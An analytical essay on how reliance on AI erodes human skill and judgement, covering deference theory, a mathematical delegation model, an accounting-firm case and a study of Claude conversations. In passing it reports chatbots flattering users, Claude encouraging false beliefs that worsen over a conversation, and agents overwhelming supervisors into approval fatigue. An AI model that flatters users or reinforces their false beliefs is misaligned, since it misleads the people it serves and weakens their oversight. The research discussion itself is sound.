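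In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) calls his view a weighing view, but he recommends deferring by default to a system with a proven advantage. He says people should withhold or reconsider their deference if the question falls outside the system's proven area, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable expert disagrees, or if they have a reason that the system's output probably doesn't reflect. Buijsman and colleagues give an example of such a reason. A system that estimates whether patients are addicted to opioids can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, and a doctor who hears about the pet has information that the system lacks.

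Lange argues that his view reduces the loss of expertise, because people have to stay engaged to notice these exceptions. But requiring people to notice exceptions does not give them the skill to do so. A deskilled radiologist could still look up where the aid has proved reliable, or ask a colleague for a second opinion, but she would find it much harder to spot a feature of the scan that the aid had missed.

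### When someone can no longer judge the adviser

Suppose the radiologist has lost so much skill that she can't tell a good aid from a bad one. On Zagzebski's view, she may let the aid's rating replace her own reasons if she conscientiously judges that this is more likely to lead her to the truth. But she could sincerely make that judgement about a bad aid. Lackey raises the same problem about people who grow up in an extremist group and judge its leaders by beliefs the group has taught them.

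Lackey's view doesn't help her much either. She can weigh the rating against her own reading, but she can't rely on that reading or on her sense of how much weight it deserves. Lackey suggests that someone who can't tell which expert is more reliable can still tell which one explains clearly and listens well. That is poor protection against a chatbot, which can explain a wrong answer fluently. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated flattering responses as better and trusted the chatbot more.

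Her best hope is evidence that doesn't depend on her own skill. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can see whether its experts succeed. For example, someone who knows nothing about engines can see that a mechanic has made the car start. In a "subtle" field such as number theory, an outsider can't tell a good proof from nonsense, though she may be able to trust the field because engineers or others with visible results depend on it. Without such a link, only people who already have the skill can identify the experts. Someone with poor judgement may then choose bad advisers who make her judgement worse, which Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber.

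Nguyen's distinction was about human experts, but it also applies to AI. Radiology is partly obvious in Nguyen's sense, because biopsies and later diagnoses show who was right about many scans. A radiologist who can't assess the AI aid herself could still have good grounds for trusting it if her hospital checks its ratings against those results.

### What lost skill can cost

Premise D leaves out several drawbacks of deferring. The most obvious is that people perform poorly when the system is unavailable. A better system may fail less often, but each outage is just as harmful to someone who can't work without the system. An accountant can ignore this risk because a spare calculator is cheap, but a hospital can ignore it only if it has a backup that won't fail at the same time.

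Lost skill also makes it harder to catch the system's errors, though better AI can more than make up for this. Suppose an AI aid makes ten errors in 100 scans and the radiologist catches five. If an improved aid makes three errors and she catches none, three errors reach patients instead of five. But if the hospital then buys a new scanner whose images the aid reads less accurately, and the aid makes ten errors again, she will miss all ten.

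She may have little warning that this has happened. Buijsman and colleagues point out that radiologists learn to recognise when an MRI scan is going wrong, for instance because the patient hasn't held her breath. AI systems usually lack such signals, and small changes to an input can make them give wildly wrong answers with high confidence. Better AI could reduce this problem further if it gave reliable warnings, such as an alert that a scan looks unlike those used to train it.

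A person may also lose the ability to judge whether the system deserves trust, which undermines premise B. More accurate AI makes her trust more likely to be correct, but doesn't give her better grounds for it, because she would trust a worse system just as readily. Other people can supply those grounds by testing the system, but they need either clearly visible results or the relevant skill themselves. A profession therefore can't safely lose a skill altogether in a field where good and bad results are hard to tell apart.

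### Losing self-government

Finally, losing skill can reduce people's control over their own decisions. Buijsman and colleagues divide this autonomy into competence, the ability to make informed judgements in one's field, and authenticity, which requires that the values behind those judgements are one's own. Deskilling reduces competence. AI can also reduce authenticity, even in people who keep their skills, by changing what they value without their noticing.

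In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI writing assistant that favoured one side. Their posts leaned towards the assistant's side, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted that opinion. The experiment doesn't show how long the change lasted.

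In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe how a single suggestion might become a lasting belief. Someone adopts a belief because of what an AI system told her, acts on it, and later applies it in other situations. In their example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a chatbot where to buy food and starts shopping at an expensive supermarket. Over time, she comes to see herself as someone who shops there, although her own values might have led her to a cheaper one. If she had asked only for prices and distances and then chosen for herself, she would still have formed her own belief about where to shop while leaving the research to the chatbot.

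Their paper is conceptual and has no new data, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Its definition also seems to cover a lot of harmless learning, such as when a student adopts a good teacher's way of seeing a problem and still uses it years later. Buijsman and colleagues provide a better test of harm when they ask whether the person could become aware that her values had changed. If she couldn't, she can't decide whether she agrees with the change.

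More accurate AI doesn't remove this problem. It may correct a person's factual mistakes, but there may be no agreed measure of accuracy for how much she should value thrift or mercy. Her satisfaction is also a poor guide to when she should defer. Stack Overflow's *AI is becoming a second brain at the expense of your first* describes a study of conversations with Claude in which some users handed over ethical judgements. Users tended to give above-average ratings to responses that weakened their control over their own lives.

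### The navigator and the judge

A ship's navigator may use an AI system for so long that she can no longer read a chart. She can still see whether the ship arrives, so she has good evidence that the system usually works. Her values are hardly at stake, because she still chooses the destination. Following the system's route is reasonable, and if she has become a poor navigator, plotting her own would be reckless.

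A good arrival record won't help if the system fails at sea or sends the ship towards rocks, so the ship needs an independent check on its position and depth, and a backup that somebody on board can use. If it has both, the navigator's lost skill matters little more than the accountant's. If it has neither, she may still be right to follow the system today, but the shipping company was wrong to let her become so dependent on it.

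A judge who can no longer decide a sentence without a risk score is worse off, even if the score is accurate. The score estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again, but a sentence may also depend on how serious the crime was, how much the defendant was to blame and whether he deserves mercy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual judgement is especially valuable when relevant information, including morally relevant information, is not readily available to the algorithm. A judge who can't begin without the score may be using its prediction in place of these other considerations.

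The judge also can't easily find out whether she is sentencing justly, because later offences may show whether the risk scores were accurate but not whether a sentence was fair. And she may have reasons to follow the score that are unrelated to its accuracy. Albright found in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright argues that a recommendation reduces a judge's liability for mistakes, and the results fit that explanation.

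One might object that judges are inconsistent, and that a score would at least treat similar defendants alike. The bail study partly supports this objection, since most of its judges made less accurate decisions when they overrode the algorithm. This suggests that the sentencing judge should usually defer to a well-tested score on the risk of another offence, but it doesn't give her a reason to let that risk decide the whole sentence.

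### A test for excessive deference

These cases suggest a test that doesn't assume the person is usually right. Her deference is excessive if at least one of these statements is true:

- She would keep deferring if the system's advice became much worse, because neither she nor anyone she relies on would find out in time.
- She defers in a recognisable kind of case where she could do better by overriding the system, judged by the goals that she or her institution has chosen.

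A hospital could plant wrong ratings from the AI aid to see whether the radiologist, or its own quality checks, caught them. It could also compare her independent readings and the aid's ratings with later diagnoses for each kind of scan. If her readings are more accurate than the aid's only for patients with breast implants, she should rely more on her own judgement for those patients and defer to the aid for the rest.

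A radiologist who accepts every rating could pass this test if the aid is better than she is on every kind of scan and her hospital would soon notice if it got worse. She might still be helpless during an outage, so the hospital would have to plan for that separately. The sentencing judge would fail if she followed even a perfectly accurate risk score in cases where she could still have recognised that blame or mercy should change the sentence.

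## When the links add up to a self-reinforcing cycle

Every link in the cycle could be real without anyone ending up helpless. A radiologist who delegates to AI might lose a little skill and then delegate a little more as a result, but these changes could get smaller each time round until they stopped. The outcome depends on how strong the links are, and studies of single links rarely measure this in a way that lets researchers combine the results.

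### When the cycle fades out

Suppose the radiologist takes on more patients and delegates an extra 10% of her scans to keep up. She gets less practice and her skill drops, so she delegates another 3%. Her skill then drops a little more, so she delegates another 0.9%, and so on. These increases add up to about 14% of her scans, so the cycle makes the original change almost half as large again before her delegation levels off. If each increase instead led to one that was 20% larger, she would keep delegating more until she had handed over every scan or something else stopped her.

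Offsets such as regular practice or noticing a serious mistake by the aid only have to keep each increase smaller than the one before, not cancel the other effects completely.

The strength of the cycle may also depend on the radiologist's current skill. If she is skilled and delegates a few scans, she might notice that she reads them better than the aid does and take them back, so the small increase in delegation would not last. If she has already lost a lot of skill, she might find that the aid does better and delegate more, which would erode her skill further.

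### Skill and delegation in equations

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, turn this idea into a mathematical model. It follows a person who faces a steady stream of similar tasks, does some of them herself and delegates the rest. The model uses five quantities:

- θ (theta) is her skill, or how well she does the tasks unaided, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- p is her delegation, the share of tasks she hands to the AI system.
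- θₐ is the AI's skill, on the same scale as hers.
- Δ (delta) is the decay rate, which sets how strongly delegation erodes her skill.
- κ (kappa) is the adaptation speed, or how quickly she changes her delegation when she sees who does better.

Her skill changes according to this equation:

Rate of change of θ = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

The term (1 − p)(1 − θ) is her gain from practice, which is larger when she does more of the tasks herself and has more left to learn. The term Δpθ is her loss from disuse, which is larger when she delegates more and has more skill to lose. The factor θ(1 − θ) slows change in skill near 0 and 1. Huang and Vishnoi include it to keep skill within those limits, and they don't claim that people learn in exactly this way.

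Her delegation depends on whether she or the AI performs worse. The model measures poor performance as a loss, (1 − skill)², which is zero for perfect work.

Rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

The square brackets contain her loss minus the AI's, so she delegates more when her loss is larger than the AI's and less when it is smaller.

The skill equation combines premises 1 and 2 of the cycle. The delegation equation replaces premises 3, 4 and 5 with the single rule that people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. The people in the model never doubt themselves or have to settle a disagreement with the AI. If the rule is roughly right, the cycle can reinforce itself without people losing confidence in themselves.

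### One long-run outcome or two

If her employer fixes the share of tasks that she delegates, her skill settles at the same level wherever it started:

Long-run θ = (1 − p) / (1 − p + Δp)

Huang and Vishnoi mostly illustrate the model with θₐ = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3. With these values and delegation fixed at 0.3, her long-run skill is 0.7 divided by 1.3, or about 0.54, compared with 1 without AI. Delegation greatly reduces her skill, but there is no cycle, because her lower skill can't change how much she delegates.

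Huang and Vishnoi prove that when a person can adjust how much she delegates, two outcomes are stable: she has a skill of 1 and delegates nothing, or she has a skill of 0 and delegates everything. A skill of 0 stands for the level of somebody who never practises, and a more general version of the model lets that level be higher.

There is also a saddle point, an unstable balance. Her skill there equals the AI's, at 0.5, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates. She delegates a third of her tasks, and at that rate her gain from practice equals her loss from disuse. Almost any small disturbance will send her towards one of the two stable outcomes.

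A boundary runs through the saddle point and separates the starting positions that lead to high skill from those that lead to low skill. The more skilled she is, the more she can delegate without crossing it. At a skill of 0.2, the boundary lies below 10% of tasks delegated, and at 0.8 it lies above 60%. Beginners are therefore the most vulnerable, although an expert can also lose her skill if she delegates enough.

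### Two trainees with nearly the same start

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on where it started or on what happened along the way. Consider two trainees who both have a skill of 0.4. One starts by delegating 30% of her tasks and the other 20%. At this level of skill, the boundary is about 24%, so they start on opposite sides of it. The table shows what happens to them and to a third trainee whose employer fixes her delegation at 30%.

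| Delegation | Skill over time | Long-run skill |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 30% | Rises steadily from 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Starts at 30%, then responds to performance | Rises to 0.43, then falls | 0 |
| Starts at 20%, then responds to performance | Keeps rising | 1 |

The trainee who starts by delegating 30% of her tasks improves at first because she gains more skill from practice than she loses from disuse. But the AI still does better, with a loss of 0.25 against her 0.36, so she delegates more. Once she delegates about 40% of her tasks, she no longer practices enough to maintain her skill. Her skill starts to fall, which makes the AI look even better, and she delegates still more.

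The trainee who starts by delegating 20% also delegates more at first, up to about 25%. But she gets enough practice to become better than the AI, and then she takes back work and improves further.

Early on, a supervisor would see both trainees delegating more and getting better. The one who delegates less improves almost twice as fast at the start, so precise tests might reveal a difference. But progress alone doesn't show which outcome a trainee is heading for.

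### Better AI and later losses

In this model, better AI makes the low-skill outcome more likely. Huang and Vishnoi prove that raising the AI's skill never raises the boundary, whatever the human's skill. If the AI's skill were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the boundary for the two trainees would fall from about 24% to about 10%, and both would end up with low skill. A good enough AI, even an imperfect one, would put anyone who delegates at least some of her tasks on the low-skill side.

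They also prove that a person who starts out less skilled than the AI gets better results with its help at first, but there is always a time after which she would have done better without it. The trainee who delegates 30% starts with an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.36 if she did everything herself. If she had practised without AI, she would have overtaken her AI-using self by the time her skill reached about 0.44, while she was still less skilled than the AI.

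This disadvantage eventually disappears if she is on the high-skill side of the boundary, but it is permanent if she is on the low-skill side. Better AI can make the early advantage last much longer, so a hospital might compare results for a year, correctly conclude that the AI had helped, and still get worse results later.

This second theorem generously assumes that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, while the AI never does, so a person who keeps practising is bound to overtake it. If the trainee could never get beyond a skill of 0.7 and the AI's skill was 0.8, her loss would be 0.09 at best and the AI's would be 0.04. Delegating everything would then produce better results for as long as the AI was available. She would still be helpless during an outage, but the model doesn't include outages.

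### How far the assumptions matter

Huang and Vishnoi varied many details of the model and kept finding two outcomes with a boundary between them. Two other results follow from the mathematics. If the AI is good at some tasks and bad at others, the equations stay the same as long as θₐ reflects its average loss. If people overestimate the AI, more of them end up with low skill, and if they underestimate it, fewer do.

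Other checks rely wholly or partly on simulations. They cover noisy feedback about performance, two separate skills, and an AI whose results depend on the skill of its user. In one check the AI improves over time, so the boundary keeps moving and can move past a person who would have kept her skill if the AI had stayed the same.

People may also learn from the AI's work, as the customer-support agents in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond seem to have done. Huang and Vishnoi represent this as a pull towards the AI's level of skill, with strength β (beta). The low-skill outcome then rises from 0 to βθₐ / (β + Δ), which is about 0.17 when β is 1 and the other parameters have their usual values. Stronger learning would bring it closer to the AI's level of 0.5 but never above it. The same pull lowers the skill of someone who is better than the AI, much like mis-skilling.

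These checks are useful, but they all keep the two assumptions that produce the result: that delegation erodes skill, and that people delegate more when the AI outperforms them. They can't show that real people behave this way or that the effects are large.

The decay rate of 2 seems particularly high. At a skill of 0.5, one delegated task undoes the progress from two practised ones. An expert with a skill of 0.9 whose employer made her delegate 30% of her tasks would gradually sink to 0.54, while still doing 70% of them herself. That is hard to believe of a radiologist with fifteen years' experience. She might well forget how to read scans if she stopped for years, but in the model, her decline depends on the share of scans she delegates, however many she still reads.

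With a decay rate of 0.1, the same expert would end up at 0.96, slightly better than she started. If people could choose how much to delegate, there would still be two stable outcomes, but someone with a skill of 0.5 would have to delegate more than about 91% of her tasks to end up at the bad one. Huang and Vishnoi did not estimate the decay rate or the adaptation speed from real people, so their model shows that a runaway cycle is possible but not that it is likely.

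The model also assumes that people get accurate feedback on how their own work compares with the AI's. A student whose teacher grades every exercise may get something close to this, but a radiologist may not learn for months or years whether she or the AI was right about a scan. If she doesn't notice that her skill has dropped, she will overestimate how well she compares with the AI and delegate less than the model predicts. Her overconfidence would slow this version of the cycle, although the model leaves out the deference that comes from no longer noticing the AI's mistakes.

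Finally, delegated tasks provide no practice in the model, but someone who carefully checks the AI's work may get a good deal of practice from it. Huang and Vishnoi leave checking and correcting for future research.

### Adding self-doubt or discomfort

The model has no variable for confidence or for the social cost of disagreeing with an AI system. The following extension, which is not in Huang and Vishnoi's paper, adds a crude one. It assumes that self-doubt or discomfort gives people a constant push of 0.05 towards delegation when they compare their own loss with the AI's:

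Rate of change of p = κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)² + 0.05]

With the AI's skill at 0.5, delegation originally stopped growing once the person's skill reached 0.50. Now it stops only when (1 − θ)² falls to 0.20, at a skill of about 0.55. When her skill is between 0.50 and 0.55, she delegates more and more to a system that is worse than she is.

The push also lowers the boundary, from about 24% of tasks to about 16% at a skill of 0.4. So the trainee who starts by delegating 20% now ends up with low skill instead of overtaking the AI. Mathematically, the push has the same effect as believing that the AI's skill is 0.55 when it is really 0.50.

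The push of 0.05 is an invented figure, and it adds almost half as much again to the AI's initial advantage over the trainees, which is only 0.11. A real push would also vary, since discomfort matters mainly in close calls, as the earlier calculation about overrides suggested. Self-doubt might grow as skill falls, which would add another feedback to the model, or it might hardly change if people don't notice their decline.

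Conversely, someone who takes pride in doing her own work might delegate less than a comparison of results would suggest, which would raise the boundary. Some of the interventions that Huang and Vishnoi analyse also work by making delegation less attractive.

### Other models of the feedback

*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* deals with broad mental abilities rather than skill at a particular task. Its equations describe fluid reasoning (which people use on unfamiliar problems), accumulated knowledge, and machine capability. Reasoning helps people gain knowledge, and knowledge supports reasoning. AI can strengthen or weaken either effect and can also change how well each ability sustains itself.

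In one example, AI makes it harder for people to sustain their reasoning but helps them turn reasoning into knowledge. If the help is proportionally smaller than the harm, both reasoning and knowledge decline. If the help is between 1 and about 1.9 times as large as the harm, knowledge improves but reasoning declines. If it is larger still, both improve. With the harm held constant, the lowest of three levels of help lowered reasoning by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 points on an IQ-like scale. At the middle level, reasoning fell by 2.1 points and knowledge rose by 3.4. At the highest, reasoning rose by 2.3 points and knowledge by 12.2.

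This is more optimistic than Huang and Vishnoi's result. In their model, more capable AI always favours the low-skill outcome. Here, greater capability tends to magnify whatever effect AI already has, good or bad.

The coevolution model can also produce a tipping point. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge enough, both abilities decline gradually as machines become more capable, until the stable level disappears. As people approach this point, they recover more and more slowly from small setbacks. With other settings, knowledge starts to undermine reasoning, and the two abilities rise and fall in a 31.5-year cycle.

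The paper presents these results as possibilities that depend on its assumptions. It varies the effects of AI systematically rather than estimating them from data on people who have used AI for years. Its model also has no variable for delegation or confidence, so it can't represent a person who delegates more because she has lost skill. Both models show that feedback can lead to sudden or lasting change, but they are weak evidence that it does so in reality, because they assume the feedback from the start.

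*The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) describes a similar cycle in words and calls it the "Delegation Feedback Loop". In this loop, as AI becomes more capable and easier to use, people hand over easier and easier tasks, even writing a two-sentence email. They lose practice, become less able and then hand over still more. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and Eliav acknowledges that no longitudinal study has tested the complete loop.

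The evidence that people delegate increasingly easy tasks is thin. Eliav cites surveys in which people reported using AI for emails and other short writing, but the surveys don't show that these people used to save AI for harder work. He also cites usage data in which the average request to an AI model grew from about 1,500 to more than 6,000 tokens (small units of text) in a year, mainly because of programming. Short requests remained the most common. These figures suggest that people were giving AI more complex work as well as simple tasks, so they may have been using it more for everything.

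The loop depends on whether people could have done the work themselves. Eliav accepts that delegating a task beyond human ability, such as reading an enormous document in one go, deprives nobody of practice. A longer request could be for a task of this kind or for a program that the user would otherwise have written and learned from, and we can't tell which from its length alone.

Eliav also concedes that there is force in the objection that any outcome could be made to fit the loop. He responds by narrowing his claims, saying, for instance, that the loop is self-reinforcing under current conditions but could be reversed. This helps, but he doesn't estimate how strong the steps are, so his account still can't be used to tell a cycle that runs away from one that fades out. For example, the radiologist whose extra 10% of delegation eventually levels off at 14% has gone through every step he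 describes.

### What would count against a runaway cycle

Huang and Vishnoi explain that researchers could test their model by recording what share of tasks people delegate over many periods, measuring the AI's loss on similar tasks, and giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Random choice matters because someone who delegates the hard cases and keeps the easy ones would otherwise look more skilled than she is.

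A person's estimated skill is 1 minus the square root of her average loss on these unaided tasks, so an average loss of 0.36 gives a skill of 0.4. The researchers could then estimate the decay rate and the adaptation speed from changes in skill and delegation over time, and use those estimates to calculate the boundary. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have demonstrated this procedure only on made-up data.

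The model predicts that people above the estimated boundary will delegate more and lose unaided skill, while people below it will delegate less and keep improving. Small changes in early delegation should matter most for people near the boundary, and better AI should lower it. Huang and Vishnoi accept that their explanation would be in doubt if a person's side of the boundary did not predict her later unaided performance, if early delegation made no difference among people who started with equal skill, or if better AI did not lower the boundary.

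Early delegation could reduce later skill for a long time even if the cycle always fades out. A more telling experiment would randomly assign some trainees to delegate more for a few months, then let everyone choose for themselves. If there is only one stable level of skill and delegation, the two groups should gradually converge. If there are two, some of the trainees who had to delegate more should still delegate more and perform worse unaided years after the assignment ended.

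## Signs of the whole cycle in workplaces and in chatbot use

Nobody seems to have observed the whole cycle in the same people. The closest evidence is a case study of an accounting firm whose staff could no longer do a task that software had done for them for years. Research on chatbot users covers far more people but doesn't follow them over time.

To see the cycle, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly and find that the changes came in the right order. Suppose a radiologist delegates more scans in January, reads them less accurately on her own by March, trusts herself less by May and overrides the aid less by July. That is one pass through the steps. If the cycle continues, she will delegate more in the autumn because of the skill she lost in the spring, and then lose still more.

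Even two passes through the cycle could be misleading, because a hospital that kept raising a radiologist's workload might produce the same pattern. A better test would give some radiologists, chosen at random, extra practice without AI outside their normal shifts. If lost skill drives delegation, they should later delegate less than colleagues with the same workload.

### An accounting firm and its software

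In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) describe an accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees that keeps the books of other companies. They call it AccComp to protect its identity. Part of its work is tracking clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. In Finland, a company can write off one amount in its accounts and a different amount for tax. These differences build up over the years, and if nobody tracks them, it becomes very hard to find where a mismatch began. There is little official guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

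AccComp bought a program that did nearly all of this. An accountant entered an asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program calculated the write-offs and produced a report that looked just like the tax office's form. The program's makers updated it whenever the law changed. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

These are the accountants mentioned earlier. Their program was not AI, so the case supports claims about AI only by analogy. Accounts also differ on how long the firm used the program. The 2018 paper gives more than a decade, while *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives seven years, from 2008 to 2015.

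The later paper describes how the accountants stopped following what the program was doing, keeping up with tax law, and checking the reports, even though they were still legally responsible for them. One accountant remembered not paying attention during training sessions because the program would handle the new rules. Another pasted the program's explanations into her replies to the tax office without much thought. The program could show the reasoning behind its calculations, but the accountants rarely looked at it.

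None of this seemed to be a problem at the time, because the program made far fewer errors than the accountants had made by hand and the tax office had little reason to contact them. Their team leader recalled that if the program showed how to report something, nobody questioned it. The accountants were deferring to the program, although they probably had few opinions of their own left to set aside.

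Two accountants interviewed for the 2018 paper worked in the same team and used the same software. One had known how to do the work and forgotten, which is deskilling. The other had never done it before the program arrived and saw little reason to understand it fully once it was automated, which is never-skilling.

### What happened when the program went away

In 2015, AccComp's managers dropped the program because they wanted one standard system for all accounting. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel. The accountants had asked the managers to keep certain features, but they couldn't list everything they needed because they didn't know everything the old program did. The people planning the new system left out the step that allocated the differences between accounting and tax write-offs, thinking of it as a "luxury feature".

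Nobody did this step by hand either, because the accountants didn't know it was necessary. Months later, clients and the tax office asked why the balance sheets didn't match. AccComp had to hire consultants from the old program's makers to trace the errors, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures again.

The accountants then taught themselves the work. They studied tax law and the old program's manual, and used the program's past reports to work out how it had reached its results. The firm ran workshops and made outside training compulsory. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues report that the accountants' skills were clearly improving by mid-2017. The damage was therefore at least partly reversible, though the researchers didn't measure whether the accountant who had once known the work recovered faster than those learning it for the first time.

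### How complacency fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with two loops. In one, the individual accountant relies on the program because the work is tedious. The program is reliable, so she becomes complacent and stops paying attention. Her skill fades, which makes the work harder to do by hand, so she needs the program even more.

The other loop is organisational. The program saved time and produced good results, so managers saw no reason to insist on training. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and teaching the others. It only encouraged the rest to attend outside courses and never tested what they knew. With less pressure to learn, they paid less attention to the work and relied on the program more. The results still looked good and the accountants had no complaints, so managers made no demands that would have kept them in practice.

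These loops differ from the cycle in the six premises because they don't involve self-doubt. One accountant said she had had "no worries whatsoever" while the program was running, which fits the unnoticed decline described earlier. Doubt came later, when the program was gone and an experienced colleague felt unsure how to do the task.

It is also doubtful that lost skill led the accountants to delegate more. The program could do almost the whole task from the day the firm installed it, so they had little more to hand over. Over the years, they seem to have grown more used to accepting its output unchecked. The best evidence that lost skill made them want to delegate is that they pleaded with managers to automate the work again after the program was removed. But fully skilled accountants might have pleaded too, because they also found the work unpleasant, and one of them, who had mostly done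 general accounting, now spent most of her time on fixed assets.

The evidence for this account is mainly people's memories. The researchers held 25 interviews with 16 people between 2016 and 2020, after the program was gone, and only four of them had lost skill themselves. Nobody had tested the accountants before, during or after the years of automation. People explaining an embarrassing failure may exaggerate how well they once understood the work, or find it convenient to blame the software. The researchers tried not to lead the interviewees, and avoided the term "skill erosion" unless an interviewee raised it. The missing allocations are also hard to attribute to interviewees' faulty memories, but an accountant who had never learned about them would have made the same mistake as one who had forgotten.

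The loops are an interpretation. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues adapted them from a standard pattern in management theory, in which a quick fix weakens a lasting solution. They then asked professional accountants whether the loops made sense, and the accountants found them relevant to their work. That is some reason to think the pattern occurs elsewhere, but not that it usually keeps getting worse, since a slight loss of skill that soon levelled off would fit the same diagram.

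### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

A chatbot company can observe far more people than a case study covers, though often only one conversation at a time. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from about a week in December 2025. As mentioned earlier, some users in this study handed over ethical judgements.

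The researchers looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning they could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that didn't fit her values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential. For example, a conversation would be rated mild if the user asked whether to send a message now but kept the decision for herself, and severe if she handed over many decisions in different parts of her life.

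Severe potential was rare. The most common of its three kinds, which concerned false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development.

These rates are approximate. The researchers found that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but that is a generous standard on a four-level scale. A conversation that a person rated mild and the model rated moderate would meet it, even though that difference decides whether the conversation counts towards the 8%.

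### Why potential is not harm

Suppose a man asks Claude to write a difficult message to his sister and sends it unchanged. He may have lost nothing if the message says what he wanted to tell her, but if he later feels that it wasn't really his, he has acted against his own values. The conversation could look the same in either case, because the difference depends on whether the message fits values he may never have mentioned.

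The researchers therefore also searched for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found harm involving false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and harm involving actions in 0.018%. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't tell the chatbot, and people who have adopted a false belief usually don't know it is false.

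Disempowerment potential is also different from deskilling and deference, both of which Sharma and colleagues accept can be harmless. Their study can show users handing over judgements, but it does not measure how well those users would have judged alone.

The study's most relevant measure of the cycle is a separate rating for reliance and dependency. The most severe cases included users who seemed unable to get through the day without AI, some of whom asked whether to shower or eat first. Conversations with more signs of dependency also had more disempowerment potential. However, the same model made both ratings from the same text, so a single alarming remark could have raised both. The researchers also couldn't tell whether these users had managed better before they had a chatbot. Some were in severe distress, which can itself make decisions difficult.

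When Claude encouraged false beliefs, the problem usually grew worse as the conversation went on. But when users handed over moral judgements or actions, they most often kept returning with the next decision without handing over more as the conversation continued.

### A rise with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues also tracked disempowerment potential over time. Because Anthropic keeps most conversations only for a limited period, they used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential increased during the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

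Growing dependence on Claude could explain this rise. A shift toward more personal subjects could also explain some of it, but not all, because the share also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot. Users with ordinary complaints may also have rated Claude less often as it made fewer basic mistakes, which would leave a larger share of ratings from people in distress.

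The rise also roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, which could have behaved differently from earlier models or attracted different users. But the increase took several months, so the releases are unlikely to explain all of it. The researchers looked at each conversation separately and did not follow individual users, so they could not tell whether dependence was growing.

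The above-average ratings mentioned earlier went to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Users also gave a thumbs up more often than usual when they appeared to have adopted a false belief, but not when they had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. This makes sense because people can't give a chatbot a low rating for harm they haven't noticed.

The ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train their models. If users reward a chatbot for making decisions for them, training could produce one that does so more often, and the company's training would become part of the cycle. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores possible responses during training. On 360 artificial prompts, choosing the responses it scored highest barely changed the rate of disempowering answers. The prompts were not typical of real use, but the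 result is some evidence that users' approval of such answers doesn't automatically make the next model give more of them.

Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Claude models rated the conversations. The company has an interest in low figures, although it also published an unfavorable rise. The researchers released their rating instructions, so other companies can apply the same test, but outsiders can't check the original conversations because they are private.

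### Employees and supervisors of AI agents

In a 2026 survey of 299 UK employees, most felt confident in AI output after a brief review. The survey also found signs that employees deferred to the output and had difficulty doing tasks without AI. All these patterns were strongest among people who used AI every day.

The employees worked in six sectors, all for organisations that had formally introduced AI tools, so the survey can't compare them with people whose employers had not. They answered only once, and nobody tested their work, so the survey has the same limits as the earlier ones of office workers and students. A brief review may have been enough, since the employees decided for themselves what "brief" meant and some tasks need little checking.

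*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* raises a similar concern about people who supervise AI agents. An agent can produce plans, commands and results faster than its supervisor can read them, and it may keep stopping to ask for permission. Supervisors can develop "approval fatigue" and start to approve requests without much attention. Some experienced programmers, for example, treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They become less familiar with the code, so they find it harder to spot mistakes the next time.

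The paper also describes a possible feedback loop in training. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve bad work, later agents may learn to produce more of it. This would make supervision harder even for a new supervisor who had lost no skill.

The position paper draws on other people's research and reports no new measurements. Some of that research supports its argument only weakly. The essay-writing study of brain connectivity, for instance, did not show that anyone had lost skill. Supervision can also fail for reasons unrelated to the cycle. A supervisor who faces thousands of lines of output may miss an error on her first day because there is too much to read. To show that supervising agents makes people worse at it, researchers would have to have the same people check similar agent logs before and after months of supervision.

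### How organisations lock the cycle in

An organisation can keep the cycle going even when its employees would prefer to stop. Suppose ten accountants can serve 100 clients by hand, and a program lets them serve 150. Once the firm has taken on the extra 50 clients, it would need five more accountants to go back to manual work. An accountant who does some of her work by hand to stay in practice will miss her target, however confident she is.

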